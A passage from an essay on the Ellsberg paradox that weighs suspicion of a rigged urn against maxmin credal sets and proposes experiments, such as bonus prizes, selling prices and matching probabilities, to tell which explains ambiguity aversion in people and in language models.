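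The three-colour urn works the same way, except that the saboteur cannot change the number of red balls. A maxmin agent that keeps the probability of red at 1/3 and lets that of black range from (1 − e)/3 to (1 + e)/3 gives all four bets the values in the table. For e = 0.2, that range corresponds to 24 to 36 black balls out of 90.

Maxmin agents whose sets of priors are not contaminated priors also have suspicious doubles. Such a double is certain that an opponent will hear its bet and then choose the worst distribution in the set. Decision theorists sometimes describe the maxmin rule this way, as a game against a malevolent Nature. Dominiak and Duersch point out that in such models the malevolence is part of the agent's preferences and does not vary with the situation. A suspicious agent, by contrast, holds a belief about a particular person, which evidence about that person can change.

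The maxmin agent has several distributions over colours, while the suspicious agent has one distribution over both the colours and what the experimenter will do. To tell them apart, an observer needs an offer whose value depends on the experimenter's conduct, such as a seal that makes tampering impossible. A suspicious agent that trusts the seal would pay up to $2 for it, while a maxmin agent that already thinks the draw is honest would pay nothing.

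Some people have accepted discounts that look too large for suspicion to explain. In *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, Camerer and Weber describe a 1964 experiment by Becker and Brownson, who selected subjects that avoided unknown odds and had them play for $1. These subjects gave up an average of 72% of the bet's expected value to draw from an urn with exactly 50 red balls instead of one with anywhere from 0 to 100. If fear of sabotage were their only reason, they must have thought sabotage 72% likely.

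When the other urn had between 40 and 60 red balls, the subjects still gave up 28%. A hostile filler who kept to those limits could cut the chance of winning only from 0.5 to 0.4, a discount of 20%. A maxmin agent that allowed every mix in the range would apply the same discount. To discount more than that, an agent would have to fear that somebody might break the announced limits or swap the ball. The subjects may also simply have overpaid.

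### Habits from a world of loaded offers

People who follow Al-Najjar and Weinstein's rule of thumb, that whoever offers a bet probably has an advantage, can bring the habit into the laboratory without believing that anyone has rigged this particular urn.

In 1986 Curley, Yates and Abrams found that subjects who said the urn could not be biased against them still avoided it. Camerer and Weber conclude that a belief in hostile odds did not cause their aversion. Suspicion could still explain the finding if it is a habit, because people may keep acting cautiously after agreeing that they have nothing to fear. But then the suspicious prior describes only how these people choose and no longer matches what they say they believe.

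Al-Najjar and Weinstein also thought that ambiguity models commit an agent to choices it should find embarrassing when events unfold in stages. The maxmin agent that allows every split of black and yellow in the three-colour urn prefers "black or yellow" ($13.33) to "red or yellow" ($6.67). Suppose it will hear whether the ball is yellow before it has to choose. A yellow ball wins either way. If the ball is not yellow, the choice is between red and black, and the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1. Red is worth at least $6.67 and black may be worth nothing, so the agent will pick red. Looking ahead, it sees that hearing the news will leave it with "red or yellow", so it would pay up to $6.67 not to hear it. An expected-utility agent never pays to avoid free information unless the information would help someone working against it.

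Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that this agent still finds the information valuable, but staying ignorant is the only way it can hold itself to the plan it now prefers. The sure-thing principle amounts to carrying out the plan one judged best at the start and making each later choice by looking only at what can still happen. Anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices has to relax at least one of these requirements. Siniscalchi wrote that Al-Najjar and Weinstein may dislike the results, but "no fundamental canon of rationality" obliges everyone else to dislike them.

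Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) went further in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, arguing that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that it is more rational to admit having no basis for a prior than to pretend to have one. This applies to sabotage as much as to colours. An agent that knows nothing about the experimenter has little reason to put the chance of cheating at 20% rather than 2% or 50%. It might instead allow any chance from 0 to 20% and value the bet by the worst case, which would again give $8. Such an agent is suspicious and also has a set of priors, so both readings can be true of it.

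### Making suspicion testable

If an observer can add any state and give it any probability, suspicion will fit almost any choice. For example, the minority of Ellsberg's subjects who preferred the unknown urn need only believe there is a 20% chance that a friendly experimenter will make them win, which raises their overall chance to 0.6 and the bet's value to $12. Bordley and Hazen count it in their model's favour that it explains at least as many violations of expected utility as its rivals do. Grant and colleagues concede that they chose s\* somewhat arbitrarily and that other stories would also work. Defenders of credal sets face much the same objection. Dominiak and Duersch note that ambiguity models can also predict every pattern of choice in Ellsberg's example, given the right parameters.

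The charge is much weaker once the hypothesis specifies who could rig what, when, and why. In most experiments the obvious candidates are the experimenters, who usually fill the urn and pay the winners, so they save money whenever a subject loses. In his doctoral thesis, Ellsberg asked readers to imagine that the person offering the bets knew no more about the urn than they did, but Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets his conditions. Even when a machine or a stock price determines the outcome, subjects may suspect that the experimenter chose that source knowing something they do not.

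Suspicion of that kind should disappear or turn into confidence if the person who fills the urn earns more when the subject wins. Several experimenters have tested this by changing who fills the urn. If the only danger is that somebody stacks the urn in advance, a subject who can name a colour after the urn is closed should worry less, unless the filler could have guessed the colour. The suspicious agent's percentage discount should also grow with the stake, because an experimenter has more reason to cheat over $2,000 than over 20 cents, whereas the maxmin agent takes off 20% at any stake.

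An experimenter should have the same motive to cheat when subjects can lose money, since making someone lose 10 francs gains the experimenter as much as denying them a 10-franc prize. Cohen, Jaffray and Said tested both gains and losses in 1985, according to Camerer and Weber. For gains, 59% of subjects avoided the unknown odds and 6% preferred them. For losses, only 25% avoided them and 33% preferred them. If subjects thought that real money would change hands, a fear of cheating cannot explain the difference. Neither can the maxmin rule, which also predicts avoidance in both cases. A 1989 study by Curley and Yates is also hard to explain either way, because its subjects wanted a premium to give up unknown odds when the chance of winning was around 0.25, where both a fear of cheating and the maxmin rule predict avoidance.

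An experiment that removed every motive and opportunity to cheat would still leave one more explanation that uses a single prior. In *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling*, Schneeweiss (1999) set his earlier game aside and proposed that people imagine the draw repeated many times and think about their average winnings. On the known urn, the average settles close to $10. If the unknown urn has either 20 or 80 red balls, with even odds, the average will settle near $4 or near $16. A risk-averse person with logarithmic utility values that prospect at $8. The calculation is the same as for the smooth agent of Klibanoff and colleagues, but here the curve of the utility function represents ordinary risk aversion. Schneeweiss admitted that his explanation swaps one kind of irrationality for another, since the subjects know that there will be only one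 draw. A person who made this mistake would discount even a sealed urn by $2 until they realized that a single ball decides the bet.

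## The case that the choice reveals neither

An agent may avoid the urn for reasons unrelated to its beliefs about the odds, though both readings assume that those beliefs explain the choice. It may dislike complicated bets, get the arithmetic wrong, or follow a rule that works in other situations. A language model may be repeating an answer it has read.

*Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (2025) describes one such mistake, the common belief that uncertain odds make a bet riskier. In the earlier example, the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 20 or 80 red balls, so a $20 bet on red has an expected value of $4 or $16. This bet has a variance of 100, the same as a bet on the known urn. The spread between the two possible urns contributes 36, and the draw from either one contributes only 64. Someone who counts the spread but overlooks the lower variance of the draw can have a 50/50 prior,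 suspect nobody, and still avoid the unknown urn.

### A bet that an unknown mix can only improve

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered people a bet for which the unknown urn is never worse than a 50–50 urn. The subject draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn, and wins $3 if the colours match. If the share of red balls is x, the chance of winning is x² + (1 − x)². This is 0.5 for an even mix and higher for any other mix, such as 0.52 when 40% of the balls are red.

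The 708 US subjects priced each bet by comparing it with a list of sure payments. In the October 2023 version of the paper, 44.6% put a higher price on the two-ball bet with the known urn than with the unknown urn. The average prices were $1.10 for the known urn and $1.01 for the unknown urn. The larger figure in the abstract, 55%, is the share of subjects who valued an ordinary one-ball 50/50 bet above the two-ball bet on the unknown urn.

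With a $20 prize, the two-ball bet on the known urn is worth $10. The agents from the earlier sections would value the unknown urn as follows.

| Agent | Two-ball bet, unknown urn |
|---|---|
| Maxmin, 0.4 to 0.6, same mix for both draws | $10.00 |
| Maxmin, 0.4 to 0.6, mix may differ between draws | $9.60 |
| Certain that there are 40 red balls | $10.40 |
| Certain that a hostile filler stacked the urn in advance | $10.00 |
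| 20% chance of a rigged draw, otherwise an even mix | $8.00 |
| 20% chance of a rigged draw, otherwise every mix equally likely | $10.72 |

A maxmin agent that understands the bet has no reason to pay for the known urn, because its worst case is an even mix. It would pay a little if it wrongly treated the two draws as coming from separate urns, since the worst case would then be 40 red balls in one and 60 in the other. Jabarian and Lazarus could not rule out this confusion, but it probably isn't enough to explain the result. On a one-ball bet, their average subject took at most 15% off the price for unknown odds. A maxmin agent with that discount who made the mistake would take only about 2% off the two-ball bet, while the average subject took off 8%. Some subjects may still hold a credal set, since a minority could have much wider ranges than the average suggests.

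Suspicion of whoever filled the urn fails to explain the choice for the same reason, since the worst the filler can do is make the mix even. Suspicion of the draw can still explain it, and Jabarian and Lazarus tested one form, the fear that someone changes the unknown urn after seeing the first ball. People with that fear should prefer to draw the second ball from the known urn, but subjects paid about the same to draw from the unknown urn first and the known urn second as to draw in the reverse order. This counts against that specific fear, but not against a vague feeling that the whole bet is loaded.

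The subjects may also have misunderstood the bet. Of the 179 who priced urns with different limits on the mix, 147 correctly gave prices that never fell as the urn became more lopsided. Seeing these examples did not make the unknown urn more attractive to them. But another group paid an average of 98 cents for a three-ball bet on the known urn, which has a 1/4 chance of paying $3 and so an expected value of 75 cents. People who overpay that much when the odds are stated may not have worked out that an unknown mix can't hurt them.

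### A dislike of complicated bets

Jabarian and Lazarus also found a discount when the odds were fully known. A bet on the known urn wins half the time whether it uses one ball or two, yet the average price fell from $1.18 for the one-ball bet to $1.10 for the two-ball bet. The more subjects disliked the two-ball bet on the unknown urn, the more they tended to dislike the two-ball bet on the known urn, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction for measurement error. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because each dislike is measured as a gap from the price of the same one-ball bet.

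Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016), in *Ellsberg Paradox*, proposed that people have a prior but subtract a fixed amount from the prizes of a complicated bet. If that amount is $2, a bet on the unknown urn with a $20 prize is worth $10 − $2 = $8. The agent needs neither a credal set nor a suspicious prior. With a $40 prize, it would value the bet at $18, while the maxmin agent would value it at $16.

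They had 717 students rank four bets. In the first version, one urn held five white chips and three black, so a bet on white won with probability 5/8. A second bet reached the same 5/8 by tossing a coin to choose between two bags with known contents, and a third did so with two tosses and four bags. The last urn held six chips of unknown colour and two of the colour the student chose. With the smaller prize, about 70% preferred the simple urn to the single coin toss, 73% preferred it to the two tosses, and 81% preferred it to the unknown chips. (Ties count as half.)

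Unknown odds cannot explain the first two figures, because the students could calculate every probability. The figures are less of a problem for the suspicious-prior reading, since a suspicious student might see each toss as another chance to be cheated. In the second version of the experiment, the unknown urn held one chip of the student's colour and one of unknown colour, so only two mixes were possible. About 72% still preferred a bet with three possible bags and stated odds. This limits how much complexity can explain, and not knowing the odds seems to have mattered separately.

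The test with larger prizes was inconclusive. A fixed deduction matters less when more is at stake, so doubling the top prize should have made the unknown urn more popular. The share choosing it over the simple urn hardly changed in the first version and fell from 20% to 11% in the second. Kovářík and colleagues suggest that people also think harder when the prize is larger, but with that addition their theory can fit either a rise or a fall. Other researchers have since found that more sophisticated subjects are still averse to unknown odds, but that in this group the aversion is not closely linked to a dislike of multi-stage bets.

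### A good rule in the wrong place

Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, asked whether people avoid the unknown urn because the experimenter usually knows more about it than they do. In sessions in Zurich, each participant picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to the others. A participant could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. Nobody had inside information, and the choice of symbol didn't affect the sender's pay. In 14 of 16 sessions, with 418 participants in all, the symbol bets were more popular than the coin. Participants in these sessions weren't paid for choosing well. In five later sessions with paid bets, where a ball was drawn from a virtual urn of the others' symbols, most participants also preferred the unknown odds.

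This is hard to explain with a maxmin agent whose range of priors is centred on even odds, since the odds were still unknown. A suspicious agent would do this once it had nobody to suspect. But Chen suggests, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein do, that people in the usual experiment misapply a rule of thumb about dealing with people who know more, so their choice need not reflect any belief about this urn. Chen also notes that when two bets differ only in how much is known about them, subjects may pick the known one because they think the experimenter expects it.

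But the participants may have thought that the symbols gave them better than even odds. In the unpaid sessions they tended to bet on the symbol they had sent, as people would if they expected others to share their taste. Chen accepts that this confidence could have hidden a small aversion to unknown odds.

### Answers a language model has read

Most people who take part in these experiments have never heard of Ellsberg, but a language model has almost certainly read the problem many times, usually followed by the statement that people choose the known urn. Some studies, such as *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), give models one of Ellsberg's original questions, and a model that recognises it can answer without weighing the options. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models took the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people do. Recall would produce this result, because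 a model that has learned that most people choose the known urn can give that answer on every trial. A real preference, even a slight one, would also produce it in a model whose answers vary little.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models do more than memorise experiments, because the effect of wording on their choices varied between scenarios. It attributes their behaviour to patterns of language that reflect a picture of the world. If that is right, a model may avoid unknown odds, even in problems it has never seen, because people write warily about unknown odds. That would be a habit of language, which the model could have without any view of what is in the urn.

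A preference for position can also look like a preference between urns. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the order. For between 24% and 53% of the pairs, the models chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. If an urn experiment always lists the known urn first, a model that picks the first option will seem to avoid unknown odds on both colours. *Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that always picking "A" may be how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and finds the habit rarer in larger models. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into an even split, so a model that still takes the known urn nearly every time is not just following position.

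### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A harder problem for both readings is that a model may have no stable value for a bet. In 2026, an experimenter made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Most of the calls concerned 28 pairs of bets in which one bet offered a better chance of a smaller prize, like an 80% chance of $10 against a 20% chance of $40. In separate conversations, each model chose between the two bets and set a selling price for each.

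The models often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. At the lowest reasoning settings, a randomly picked choice and a randomly picked pair of prices ranked the bets differently 48.4% of the time. Of this total, 38.9 percentage points were in this direction and 9.5 were in the other, so random variation cannot explain the pattern. At the highest settings, the total fell to 30.7%. The order of the bets was exactly balanced. People show the same reversal, which psychologists first reported in the 1970s.

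These bets stated every probability, so neither ignorance nor caution about unknown odds was involved. The maxmin rule and expected utility both give each bet one value, so an agent that always followed either would choose the bet it priced higher. If a model's choices don't match its prices, the 0.40 worked out from its prices may not predict which urn it takes. The mismatch might be smaller for urns, though, because the two urns in Ellsberg's problem offer the same prize. The reversals occurred when one bet had the better chance and the other had the larger prize, and the models were much more consistent when one bet was simply better.

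Two other experiments suggest that a valuation from one question may not carry over to another. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), rewording the questions greatly changed how much models seemed willing to pay. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 14 phrases such as "unlikely" and found the stated chance at which a model chose the phrase and the number equally often, which is close to a matching probability. When they replaced the numbers in other bets with phrases the model had treated as roughly equivalent, the choices became less consistent and the estimated attitudes to risk changed.

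### What would count against this view

The view that the choice reveals neither would be weaker if a model's choices changed as one of the two theories requires, in problems without a famous original. A test could replace the urns with two parcel depots, only one of which has a stated rate of on-time delivery, and gradually lower that rate. A maxmin agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 should switch to the other depot once the stated rate falls below 0.4, whether $20 or $200 is at stake. If it learns that the other depot's rate is between 0.45 and 0.55, it should switch at 0.45 or above. An agent that deducts a fixed $2 for complexity would switch at 0.4 when $20 is at stake, but at 0.49 when $200 is. A learned preference for stated odds would not by itself predict a switch at any of these points.

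The two-ball bet looks like Ellsberg's problem but has a different answer. A model that chooses the known urn in both problems, while correctly explaining that an uneven mix helps in the two-ball bet, is probably repeating the famous answer. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to the St. Petersburg game, a bet with infinite expected value for which people will pay only a limited sum. It changes the structure of the game to see whether a model evaluates the bet coherently or just gives a human-sounding figure.

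Researchers can also test for copying directly. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) invents two currencies of equal value, tells models that people prefer 26 of one to 28 of the other, and then asks for the models' own choices. An urn version could describe a town where everybody prefers unknown odds. If a model then switched to the unknown urn, its earlier caution was probably copied too.

People have passed a test of this general kind. Dembo and colleagues had subjects divide money among assets at many different prices without knowing all the odds, and compared them with people who made the same choices but knew them. The two groups' choices were about equally consistent with maximising a utility function. The argument that there is no stable valuation to find is therefore weaker for people than for language models.

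### Describing a habit

A defender of either reading can reply that the origin of a habit doesn't matter, because Savage's theorem and the maxmin theorem describe only choices. A credal set from 0.4 to 0.6 fits valuations of $8 and $10 equally well whether a model absorbed them from training text or reached them by careful reasoning. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, similarly measures how closely a model's choices follow expected utility without assuming anything about how the model reaches them. He also found that, with realistic amounts of data, choices between uncertain options provide little information about beliefs and utilities separately.

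The reply is sound but limited. The description does make predictions, since the maxmin formula implies that the model will pay the full $10 for a hedge across both colours and discount bets on the unknown urn by 20% at any stake. If it does, the formula is a useful summary of its behaviour, whatever produced that behaviour. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will value a bet the same way when somebody rewords it, or narrow its range of priors when it learns more about the mix. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that what a language model does in one task need not constrain what it does in the next.

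A habit can also look like a credal set. A model that keeps its $8 price for a sealed urn behaves like the maxmin agent, but it may be ignoring the seal because only the words "unknown mix" trigger its habit. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would also have to give the model information about the mix, which should change the maxmin agent's price.

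## Do models avoid both sides of the same bet?

A model may avoid betting on red from the unknown urn because it thinks red is unlikely or because it dislikes unknown odds. To tell which, an experimenter has to offer a bet on black as well. Two papers from January 2026 tested language models on Ellsberg's urns, but only one covered bets on both colours.

### When red always wins

*Sparks of Rationality* tested versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 on a choice between two urns. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified ratio. Drawing a red ball won the prize in every trial. The researchers varied the prize and the wording, shuffled the order of the two options, and told each model to pick exactly one. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, which the paper describes as near-complete ambiguity aversion.

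A probability of 0.49 for red in the unknown urn is enough to explain this. With a $30 prize, the unknown urn would be worth $14.70 and the known urn $15, so an agent that always takes the more valuable bet would choose the known urn in every trial, whatever the prize. The choice rate shows how reliably a model picks the known urn, but not how much it would give up to bet on it. The researchers also had the models give their single most likely answer instead of sampling, so a model with even a slight preference for the known urn would pick it every time it saw the same prompt.

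Olmo3-7B Instruct mostly chose based on the order of the options. Because the order was shuffled, its choices split evenly between the urns, which made it seem neutral at first. Reporting the choice rate separately for each order would reveal such a pattern.

The researchers also tried to induce sadness in the models, because sadness seems to weaken ambiguity aversion in people. When they added a sadness vector to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, the models chose the known urn less often. Prompting Qwen3-4B to act sad made it choose the known urn modestly more often. Neither method gave the models information about the urn or who was offering the bet. A change in caution therefore explains the shift more easily than a change in belief, although adding a vector to a model's activations could alter both.

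### Red, then black

The prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* is closer to Ellsberg's own questions. It describes Urn C, with 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U, with 100 balls that are red or black in unknown proportion. The model chooses an urn for a $20 bet on red, and then for a $20 bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered both questions 100 times, and chose Urn C for both bets every time.

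A model that answered this way 97% of the time would do so in every run in only about one of 20 sets of 100 runs, so the true rate for this prompt is probably at least 97%. But every run used the same text, so the result is little evidence about other wordings.

An agent with a fixed P(red) of 0.49 would have chosen the unknown urn when betting on black. The result therefore rules out a fixed pessimistic prior if the models were not just breaking ties and if they assumed both questions were about the same urn, but the prompt doesn't ensure either condition.

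The models had no way to report indifference, so an agent with a 50/50 prior could have named the known urn twice just to break ties. The paper still classes that pair of answers as human-like and irrational. The known urn also came first in both questions. The models could reject the first option when they preferred the second. In another question with the same layout, all four turned down an even chance of $1,000, listed first, for a sure $500 in every run. But a model with no preference between the urns might still have defaulted to the first.

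Adding "indifferent" as a third answer might not help. *Sparks of Rationality* allowed that answer in some of its other tests and reproduces Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The model went back and forth over whether it could have preferences about money it could never receive. It concluded it should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

The prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* also tells the model to treat each scenario as completely separate. The second question reuses the names Urn C and Urn U without describing the urns again, so a model could assume they are the same two urns or a new pair. If the urns are new, an experimenter could have left red out of the first unknown urn and black out of the second. A model with a single prior that allowed a 20% chance of this would put the chance of winning each bet at 0.4 and avoid both.

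A maxmin agent that combined the two bets would have no reason to avoid the unknown urn, because the bets hedge each other. Telling the model to keep the questions apart prevents this, but also makes it easier to treat each question as involving a newly rigged urn. It would be better to tell the model that both questions concern one urn, which somebody filled before either question was written, and ask it to judge each bet as if it were the only one.

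The two answers also came in a single reply, with red first, so the answer about red was part of the model's input when it generated the answer about black. The second choice may therefore repeat the first. An experimenter could avoid this by describing both bets in every conversation and asking for a decision on only one.

The researchers told models to think as rational investors who use expected utility, which could in principle help separate the two readings. A suspicious agent already maximises expected utility, so the instruction should not change its choice, whereas a maxmin agent that obeyed would have to settle on one prior and would lose its reason to avoid both colours. The instruction reduced human-like answers by only about 4 percentage points, but this is an average across all twelve models and all six questions about preferences, so it does not show how the urn answers changed.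 A suspicious model might also take the instruction as a hint to assume even odds.

### Urn gambles and newer models

The four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the problem is famous enough that they could have learned the usual answer. Helzner's urn study, published in June 2026, used less familiar gambles, although its models were not much newer. In 8 of his 30 gambles, the prompt gives the number of balls of every colour. In 12 it gives limits, such as at least 15 black balls among 60 that are black or yellow, and in 10 it gives the count for one colour only. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made 1,500 choices, facing 100 problems three times in different orders at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

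Helzner pooled the three groups to estimate how closely the choices followed expected utility, so, as he notes, the study does not test for ambiguity aversion. He lists an analysis by group as future work, but that alone would not identify it. If the models chose the third group less often, the reason could be an aversion to unknown odds or a lower estimate of the chance of winning. To tell these apart, an experimenter would also need pairs of bets on opposite colours from the same urn, and a statistical model that made the two probabilities add up to 1.

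Helzner explains in his July 2026 paper that the maxmin rule is hard to fit to such data because its value function has kinks where the worst prior changes, and his estimation method cannot handle kinks directly. Smoothing them would add another parameter, and the data might not distinguish its effect from that of the parameter for how consistently the AI system chooses. He expects the smooth ambiguity model to be easier to fit.

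*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 language models on a different kind of choice, between risky options. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to choose rationally and were not affected by the order of the options, while conversational models were less rational and were affected by it. Order may therefore matter less when reasoning models choose between urns, though *Sparks of Rationality* found a strong preference for the known urn in reasoning models too.

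The urn test has to rely on a model's choices, because a model can evidently state a sensible probability and then choose as if it held another. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, which tested models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, found that cues with no bearing on the payoffs changed the models' investment recommendations while their stated probabilities stayed close to what Bayes's rule gives. So if a model states a probability of 0.5 for red but pays to avoid the unknown urn, it may still be choosing as if red were less likely.

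### A bonus for the unknown urn

A small change to the prizes removes ties. Suppose the unknown urn pays $22 and the known urn still pays $20. An agent with a 50/50 prior values the unknown urn at $11 and should take it for either colour. An agent with P(red) = 0.49 should do the same, because its bets on the unknown urn are worth $10.78 for red and $11.22 for black.

An agent with a fixed prior cannot avoid both colours at these prizes. To turn down the bet on red, it needs $22 × P(red) to be less than $10, so P(red) must be below 5/11. The same limit applies to P(black) if it also turns down the bet on black. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 10/11, but they must add up to 1. This holds even if utility is not proportional to money, because at least one colour must have a probability of 1/2 or more, and half the utility of $22 is more than half the utility of $20.

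The maxmin agent with a range from 0.4 to 0.6 still avoids both colours, because each bet is worth only 0.4 × $22 = $8.80 to it. An agent that sees a large enough chance of sabotage also avoids both. If that chance is e and the agent otherwise considers the colours equally likely, a bet on the unknown urn is worth (1 − e) × $11, which is less than $10 only if e is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Grant and colleagues recommend a change of this kind for Ellsberg's one-urn problem and for other experiments with two pairs of bets. They slightly worsen one of the bets that people usually prefer, so that a person who still prefers it cannot have been indifferent originally. They note that this makes the test one-sided. When the unknown urn pays more, a model that chooses it for both colours may be neutral about ambiguity or may like it. They also warn that the change must be large enough to matter to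 the subject, since people make mistakes over differences they hardly care about.

The larger the prize on the unknown urn, the more suspicious an agent must be to avoid both colours out of suspicion alone. If the prize is $X, it must put the chance of sabotage above 1 − 20/X, which is 20% at $25 and 50% at $40. Raising the prize until the model switches would measure its discount on the unknown urn, but any switching point fits some level of suspicion. For example, the maxmin agent and an agent with a 20% suspicion would both switch at $25.

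The figure of 1/11 assumes that utility is proportional to money. If utility grows with the square root of money, the extra $2 matters less, and a suspicion of about 4.7% is enough to make an agent avoid the unknown urn. To avoid this problem, the experimenter can keep both prizes at $20 and make the known urn worse, with 5 winning balls out of 11. A 50/50 agent should still prefer the unknown urn, and a suspicious one needs a suspicion above 1/11 to avoid it, however it values money. The one-choice test from Kuzmics and colleagues, with 49 winning balls out of 100, works the same way but rules out only suspicions of up to 2%.

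Lowering the odds on the known urn has another advantage over raising the prize on the unknown one. A suspicious agent may see a higher prize as bait, and if its suspicion grew with the prize, it could keep refusing the unknown urn however large the prize became. Removing winning balls from the known urn doesn't make the offer on the unknown urn look more generous.

The bonus would be a good test for Qwen3-4B. In another task, *Sparks of Rationality* had it choose between sure sums and gambles with stated odds, where the gambles were worth 5% to 15% more or less than the sure sums. With its reasoning turned on, the model switched sharply to the gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value was higher. Paying $33 on the unknown urn and $30 on the known one would create a 10% gap in expected value, within that range, for an agent that treats both urns as 50/50. If Qwen3-4B had been taking the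 known urn only to break ties, it should switch to the unknown one.

If the model refuses the bonus on both colours, neither a fixed prior nor a tie-break can explain its choices, but a fixed dislike of complicated bets still can. An agent that deducts $2 for complexity values a $22 bet on the unknown urn at $9, and would not switch until the prize passed $24. An agent with incomplete preferences might also refuse if it habitually took the known urn whenever it could not rank the two.

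### Asking for a price

Another remedy from Grant and colleagues is to ask for the certainty equivalent of every bet. One way is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which the subject names the lowest price at which it would sell the bet, and a random device then generates an offer. The subject sells at the offer if it is at least as high as the named price, and otherwise keeps the bet. Naming too high a price risks losing a good sale and naming too low a price risks making a bad one, so an expected-utility agent does best by naming the bet's true value to it.

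This rules out tiny suspicions because nobody is indifferent between two different sums of money. An agent with a 1% suspicion of sabotage would value the unknown urn at $9.90. A suspicion that small can't explain why a model values a bet on either colour at $8, though a 20% suspicion could.

Grant and colleagues advise against treating every difference between prices, however small, as a real preference, since the subject may have made a mistake or not cared enough to be exact. A language model that tends to answer in whole dollars would report a $9.90 valuation as either $10, which hides a 1% suspicion completely, or $9, which exaggerates it. Grant and colleagues also count a contradiction between a model's prices and its choices as a violation of expected utility, but it would not be evidence for a credal set.

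Prices also reflect the agent's attitude to risk, as well as its discount for unknown odds. Take a suspicious agent whose utility grows with the square root of money. It values a chance q of $20 at q² × $20, so it would price the known urn at $5 and a 0.4 chance on the unknown urn at $3.20, which is 36% lower. An observer who assumed that utility was proportional to money would conclude that the agent put the chance of sabotage at 36%, when the agent actually put it at 20%.

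### Matching the odds

The agent's attitude to money doesn't affect the result if the experimenter looks for a matching probability instead of a price, because both bets then have the same prize. The matching probability is 0.4 for any agent that gives the bet on the unknown urn a 0.4 chance of winning, including the agent with square-root utility.

Wang and colleagues compared phrases such as "unlikely" with a stated percentage chance of winning $100. Their prompt would need little change to use an urn of unknown mix in place of the phrases. It always puts the percentage first and tells the model not to reason, so an urn version should vary the order and also let the model reason.

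Binmore and colleagues used a similar method with people. They replaced the urn with a deck of cards in which the share of red cards, R, was known and the rest were black or white in unknown proportion. They estimated two values of R for each subject by asking a few questions and changing R after each answer. The subject was indifferent between betting on red and betting on black at the first value, r₁, and between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white" at the second, r₂. Someone with a sharp prior who follows the sure-thing principle must have r₁ = r₂, because the two bets in each comparison have the same result if the card is white.

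Suppose that an agent thinks black and white are equally likely, but also sees a 20% chance that somebody will swap them whenever that makes it lose. It then estimates its chance of winning a bet on black as 0.4 × (1 − R), which equals R when R is 2/7, or about 0.29. In the second comparison, it is indifferent when 1 − R = R + 0.4 × (1 − R), so R is 3/8, or 0.375. Between 0.29 and 0.375, it avoids the unknown odds in both comparisons. A maxmin agent with the corresponding range of priors switches at the same two points. A gap between r₁ and r₂ therefore rules out a fixed prior, and the size of the gap shows how much suspicion would be needed to explain the choices instead.

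### Three colours and two indices

Aurélien Baillon, Zhenxing Huang, Asli Selim and Peter Wakker published a more general method in 2018. It needs three events, exactly one of which must happen, such as drawing a red, black or yellow ball from an urn of unknown mix. The experimenter finds the matching probability for each colour and for each pair of colours, which makes six in all. Let s be the average for the single colours and c the average for the pairs. The two indices are

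b = 1 − s − c

a = 1 − 3 × (c − s)

The first, b, measures ambiguity aversion and is positive when the agent requires better odds on the unknown urn, on average, than a sharp prior would justify. The second, a, measures insensitivity, or how little the matching probability rises when a bet wins on two colours instead of one. For an agent with a sharp prior, c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, so c − s is 1/3 and a is zero.

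This holds however lopsided the prior is. Suppose the agent gives red, black and yellow probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 1/3. The pairs then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 2/3 because each colour appears in two of the three pairs. Both indices are therefore zero. An observer can use them without knowing which colour, if any, the agent thinks is rare.

A maxmin agent whose credal set is a contaminated prior starts from the same three probabilities but allows a 20% weight on any other distribution. Its worst-case chance of winning is 0.8 times the original probability, for both single colours and pairs. So s is 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.267, and c is about 0.533. This gives b = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a = 1 − 3 × 0.267 = 0.2.

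An agent with one prior and a 20% suspicion of sabotage also multiplies its original probability of winning by 0.8, whichever colours it bets on, so its indices are again 0.2 and 0.2. The indices can distinguish a fixed pessimistic prior from either contaminated priors or suspected sabotage, but they can't distinguish contaminated priors from suspected sabotage, because the two are equivalent.

The indices can separate other agents that a two-colour test would treat as the same.

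| Agent | Average for one colour (s) | Average for two colours (c) | Aversion (b) | Insensitivity (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp prior of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
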